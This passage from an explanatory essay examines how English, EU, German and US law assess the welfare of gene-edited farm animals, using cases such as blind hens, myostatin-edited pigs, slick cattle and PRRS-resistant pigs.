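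Ministers could settle all of these questions by making regulations under section 25 of the Act, which lets them prescribe when an animal's welfare "is, or is not," to be regarded as adversely affected. Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Ministers could tighten the test, for example by requiring trials in more than one kind of housing, or loosen it, for example by disregarding small losses.

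The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, sees section 25 as a way to create enforceable breeding standards. It wants these to stop breeders from enhancing traits merely so that animals can better endure poor conditions, and from reducing animals' capacity to enjoy a good life. Either requirement could rule out blind hens, even in a shed where they fared better than sighted ones. The Council's standards would therefore forbid some changes that a no-worse-off rule allows.

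### Are the animal provisions in force?

Parliament passed the Act in March 2023, but at that point the section on the advisory body's report came into force only "for specified purposes". The full procedure for animals needs further regulations. Ministers made such regulations for plants in 2025, but the Nuffield Council reported that year that the government had no immediate plans to do the same for animals.

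In April 2026 the Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on breeding and breeding technologies in commercial livestock agriculture* confirmed that ministers had still not made the regulations for animals. Until they do, the rules for genetically modified organisms continue to apply to precision-bred animals. The Ecologist's *Gene edited meat 'on dinner plates soon'* reported in May that new legislation might be weeks away, but there is no sign that it followed.

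A trade deal has since made the animal provisions less likely to matter. According to FarmingUK's *New UK-EU trade deal sparks hopes and concerns across farming*, Britain and the EU agreed on 20 November 2026 that Britain would align with EU food and farming rules, with a target date of 1 March 2028. HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026) explains that a temporary exception covers England's precision-bred plants but not its animals. England will revoke its whole precision-breeding framework on 17 October 2029. Even if the animal regulations took effect at the start of 2027, developers might have only 14 months to use them before EU law applied.

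As of late 2026, nobody appears able to sell a precision-bred farm animal in England under the Act. The Act is still useful as a detailed attempt to regulate modified animals, and any law based on assessing an animal's new traits would have some of the same gaps.

### Whole animals and several generations

The Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the British governments, wants assessments to be "holistic rather than purely trait-based" and to cover the animals' whole lives and several generations, on farms as well as in laboratories. The Nuffield Council similarly argued in its evidence to Parliament on the Bill that focusing on single traits distracts from how an animal's biology and surroundings interact.

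In one of the Committee's examples, researchers edited the myostatin gene, which normally restrains muscle growth, in two breeds of pig. Every Large White piglet with two edited copies had weak hind legs and died within a day or two. In Meishan pigs, a fatty Chinese breed, 216 animals over five generations had normal posture and movement. A trial in Meishans alone would not have revealed the harm to Large Whites. The unedited animals in a trial therefore have to come from the breed that farmers will use, and a developer who crosses the edit into another breed needs to repeat the trial in that breed.

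Regulators who examine the whole animal still need a comparison. An examination can show that an edited pig is lame and therefore badly off, but only a comparison with unedited pigs of the same breed can show whether the edit caused the lameness, which is what matters under the Act.

The Committee often couldn't get the evidence it wanted. Breeders and researchers tended to send it data on health, and it had to remind them that a healthy animal can still be frustrated or afraid. For a fast-growing salmon with an added growth-hormone gene, it could find no peer-reviewed study that compared the fish with unmodified controls, so it declined to comment on how the gene affected their welfare. Regulators in the United States and Canada had approved the salmon a decade earlier, in 2015 and 2016.

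### How the European Food Safety Authority compares animals

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses modified animals for the EU. Its guidance is to compare each one with another animal, usually a conventionally bred one whose genetic background is as close as possible to its own. This approach has had little practical use because the EU has not yet authorised any genetically modified animal for food or feed.

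Sometimes there is no suitable comparator, for example because a modification changes so much that no conventional animal is similar enough. When this happens with food from modified crops, EFSA assesses the food in its own right. An assessor could do the same for an animal's welfare, because EFSA doesn't define welfare by comparison. *New developments in biotechnology applied to animals* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2025), EFSA's review of gene editing, defines it as an individual's state "as regards its attempts to cope with its environment". Welfare is good if the animal is healthy, comfortable, well nourished and safe, can express key aspects of behaviour, and is free of unpleasant states such as pain, fear and distress.

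An assessor can check most of that list without a second animal, except for "key" behaviour. If a hen has lost the urge to nest, someone has to decide whether nesting is still key. Judging by ordinary hens brings back the species norm, while judging only by what this hen tries to do means that the standard depends partly on the modification being assessed.

The review's best-known conclusion is that small edits at chosen sites pose no new hazards compared with older genetic techniques or conventional breeding. This conclusion compares techniques, so it doesn't show that edited animals fare as well as unedited ones. It means that editing can go wrong in the same kinds of ways as breeding, which has produced lame broilers and cattle that struggle to give birth. The review also found that the most common aim of the edits in the scientific literature was more meat or fibre. An edit for faster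 growth could make chickens lamer without posing a new hazard, because breeding already causes lameness.

Casacuberta and colleagues accept that EFSA's existing guidance only partly covers animal health and welfare and may need additions case by case. They also recommend considering harms that occur during a product's development, where these are informative, because the early steps can produce animals with unintended defects.

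A formal comparison can also rest on very little evidence. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that food from the edited slick cattle was low-risk. Dolezel and colleagues report that the agency found no difference in health or development between the edited cattle and conventional cattle after a short observation of two edited animals. The developers had not tested whether the two coped better with heat, but inferred it from cattle that have the mutation naturally. That is a reasonable guess about the coat, but the edited gene codes for a receptor for prolactin, a hormone involved in more than 300 biological functions. Observing two young animals could reveal a severe defect but not a modest loss of fertility or milk production.

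The evidence has since improved. The Animal Welfare Committee cites a 2024 study in which edited Angus and Jersey cattle regulated their temperature better than unedited controls and weighed more at 469 days. However, the Committee notes that the extra weight might have come from the edit's effects elsewhere in the body.

### Laws that set a fixed bar

Under other laws, the test is whether a kind of animal can live acceptably, whatever its parents or siblings were like. EU Directive 98/58/EC, which protects farmed animals, has two clauses that apply this test, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. The Animal Welfare Committee reprints the British versions.

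The breeding clause bans natural or artificial breeding that causes, or is likely to cause, suffering or injury to any of the animals concerned. It exempts breeding that is likely to cause only minimal or momentary suffering, or that might require interventions that cause no lasting injury. The keeping clause allows people to farm animals only if they can reasonably expect, from the animals' genes or visible traits, to keep them without harm to their health or welfare.

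"Detrimental effect" seems to call for comparing a farmed animal with the same animal unfarmed, which makes little sense if the animal would not exist without farming. The clause is more useful if we read it as requiring that animals of this kind be able to live on a farm in good health and reasonable comfort. Both clauses apply however the breeder produced the animal, so they cover the selective breeding that Rollin's rule and the 2023 Act leave out.

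Section 11b of Germany's Animal Welfare Act similarly forbids people to breed vertebrates, or alter them by biotechnology, if the evidence suggests that the animals' inherited traits will cause them pain, suffering or harm. One of its tests is whether body parts or organs will be missing, deformed or unfit for the use normal to the species. The ban therefore combines a fixed bar with a species norm. Blind hens would clearly fall short of the norm, so the argument would be about whether their blindness caused them suffering or harm. The ban exempts animals that are necessary for science, much as Shriver's rule does.

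Suppose a company edits double-muscled cattle to be hornless. The edit spares each calf a painful procedure and does no harm, so the company could honestly make the declaration the 2023 Act requires. But the cattle would still have the trait that makes their births difficult. The Committee reports that Belgian Blues, a double-muscled breed, need Caesareans more often than many other breeds, and it links double muscling to reduced fertility and smaller internal organs. Taken literally, the keeping clause gives a strong reason not to farm these cattle at all.

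The opposite can happen too. If hens from a thriving line were edited to enjoy dustbathing slightly less, they would fail the Act's test, because the trait would adversely affect their welfare on any theory that counts pleasure. But they would probably satisfy the Directive, because the edit would cause no suffering or injury and they could still live well on a farm.

Nobody can lower a fixed standard by starting with an animal that is already badly off, but the standard may have little effect in practice. Double-muscled cattle remain in commercial use although the clauses have applied for decades. The exception in the breeding clause may partly explain this, since a breeder can argue that a Caesarean is an intervention with no lasting injury. A vague standard is also hard to enforce against an established breed, because a court that applied "any detrimental effect" literally might have to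 condemn much of modern livestock farming. Under a comparative test, regulators consider only whether the next change makes welfare worse, so existing herds are not threatened.

### Pigs that resist PRRS

Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) is a viral disease that causes abortions, kills piglets and damages the lungs of pigs that survive. The virus infects immune cells called macrophages with the help of CD163, a protein on their surface. Pigs without this protein, or without one small section of it, don't become infected.

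*CRISPR mediated PRRS resistant pigs* (Khan, Korai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments. In a 2016 American trial, researchers removed the whole CD163 protein, exposed the pigs to the North American type of the PRRS virus, and detected no infection. A 2017 study found that sows without CD163 did not pass the virus to their unborn piglets. That same year, a British team showed that macrophages missing only a small section of the protein resisted both main types of the virus and otherwise worked normally. In 2019, Chinese researchers exposed pigs with this smaller edit to a highly dangerous strain, compared them with unedited siblings, and detected no infection in the edited pigs. A 2024 study reported that pigs inherited the resistance and grew normally.

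The effects depend on how CD163 is edited. Pigs with one section of the protein replaced by a human-like version resisted one type of the virus but caught the other. Removing the whole protein gives strong resistance, but CD163 also helps repair tissue, manage iron and calm inflammation. The Animal Welfare Committee therefore prefers the smaller edit, which seems to preserve those functions.

The FDA approved pigs with the smaller edit in April 2025. Its file included tests against virus samples from the main American lineages, evidence on the pigs' safety, and evidence on whether the edit stayed stable over generations. By April 2026, Brazil and Colombia had also approved PRRS-resistant pigs.

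These trials are good evidence that edited pigs fare better than unedited pigs when both are exposed to the virus. But a farmer's unedited pigs may be vaccinated, or may live in a herd that stays free of the virus. Khan and colleagues describe vaccination as variable and incomplete in the field, so resistance would probably still help a vaccinated herd. In a herd that is never exposed, the edit brings no benefit, and even a small undetected harm would leave the pigs worse off. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, but a slight weakness against other infections would be most likely to show on a commercial farm.

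| Test | Likely result for the pigs | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Act: no trait harms the animal | Pass | A hidden cost to immunity that appears only on farms |
| Directive: breeding causes no suffering or injury | Pass for an established line | Harm to the founders or surrogate mothers in the laboratory |
| Directive: farmers can keep them without detriment | Depends on the rest of the pig | Lameness or another weakness already in the line |
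| Nuffield Council's proposed standard | Depends on the breeder's purpose | Breeding them to endure overcrowding |

None of these tests would necessarily detect harm to other animals. The Committee describes chickens that researchers edited to resist bird flu. Nine out of ten avoided infection at a low dose, but some became infected at higher doses and carried a mutated virus that could get around the edit. Such a virus might spread to unedited flocks. The Act's welfare declaration covers only the edited animal and its progeny, so the edited birds could be better off than their siblings while other farmers' birds were harmed. Khan and colleagues predict that the PRRS virus will escape resistance in the host less easily than it escapes a vaccine, but the virus evolves quickly.

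### Will resistance excuse worse housing?

In 2023 the Nuffield Council and a public research funder brought together 80 people from across the UK to discuss gene editing in farmed animals. The participants liked edits that clearly helped the animal, but said it would be unacceptable to make pigs resistant to disease so that they could be kept in overcrowded or otherwise poor conditions.

To illustrate the worry with invented numbers, suppose a healthy pig scores 50 for welfare, a pig with PRRS scores 10, and a fifth of an unedited herd has the disease. That herd's average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. A resistant herd in the same building averages 50. If the farmer then adds more pigs, and the crowding lowers each pig's score by 10 points, the resistant herd's average drops to 40. The edit raises the average by 8 points, so crowding that lowers it by more than that leaves the resistant herd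 worse off than the unedited one.

A trial that keeps edited and unedited pigs in identical pens can't detect this loss from crowding. It is also unclear whether the loss would count under the 2023 Act, since the crowding would be the farmer's doing and not strictly an effect of the trait. The Animal Welfare Committee acknowledges the concern, but says that it applies to all livestock farming and that other animal welfare law deals with it. Relying on other law is reasonable only where the housing rules are strict, because a legal minimum doesn't stop a farmer who now keeps pigs in conditions well above it from lowering those conditions towards it.

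Still, the welfare case for PRRS-resistant pigs is much stronger than the one for blind hens. Better housing removes any benefit of blindness, but the PRRS virus reaches even well-run herds, carried by new animals, vehicles, equipment and people. A resistant pig would therefore be better off than an unmodified one in a spacious straw-bedded barn as well as in a crowded shed, provided the virus was present and the edit did no hidden harm. Regulators could protect that gain by authorising the pigs on condition that farmers don't increase the number of animals in each pen.
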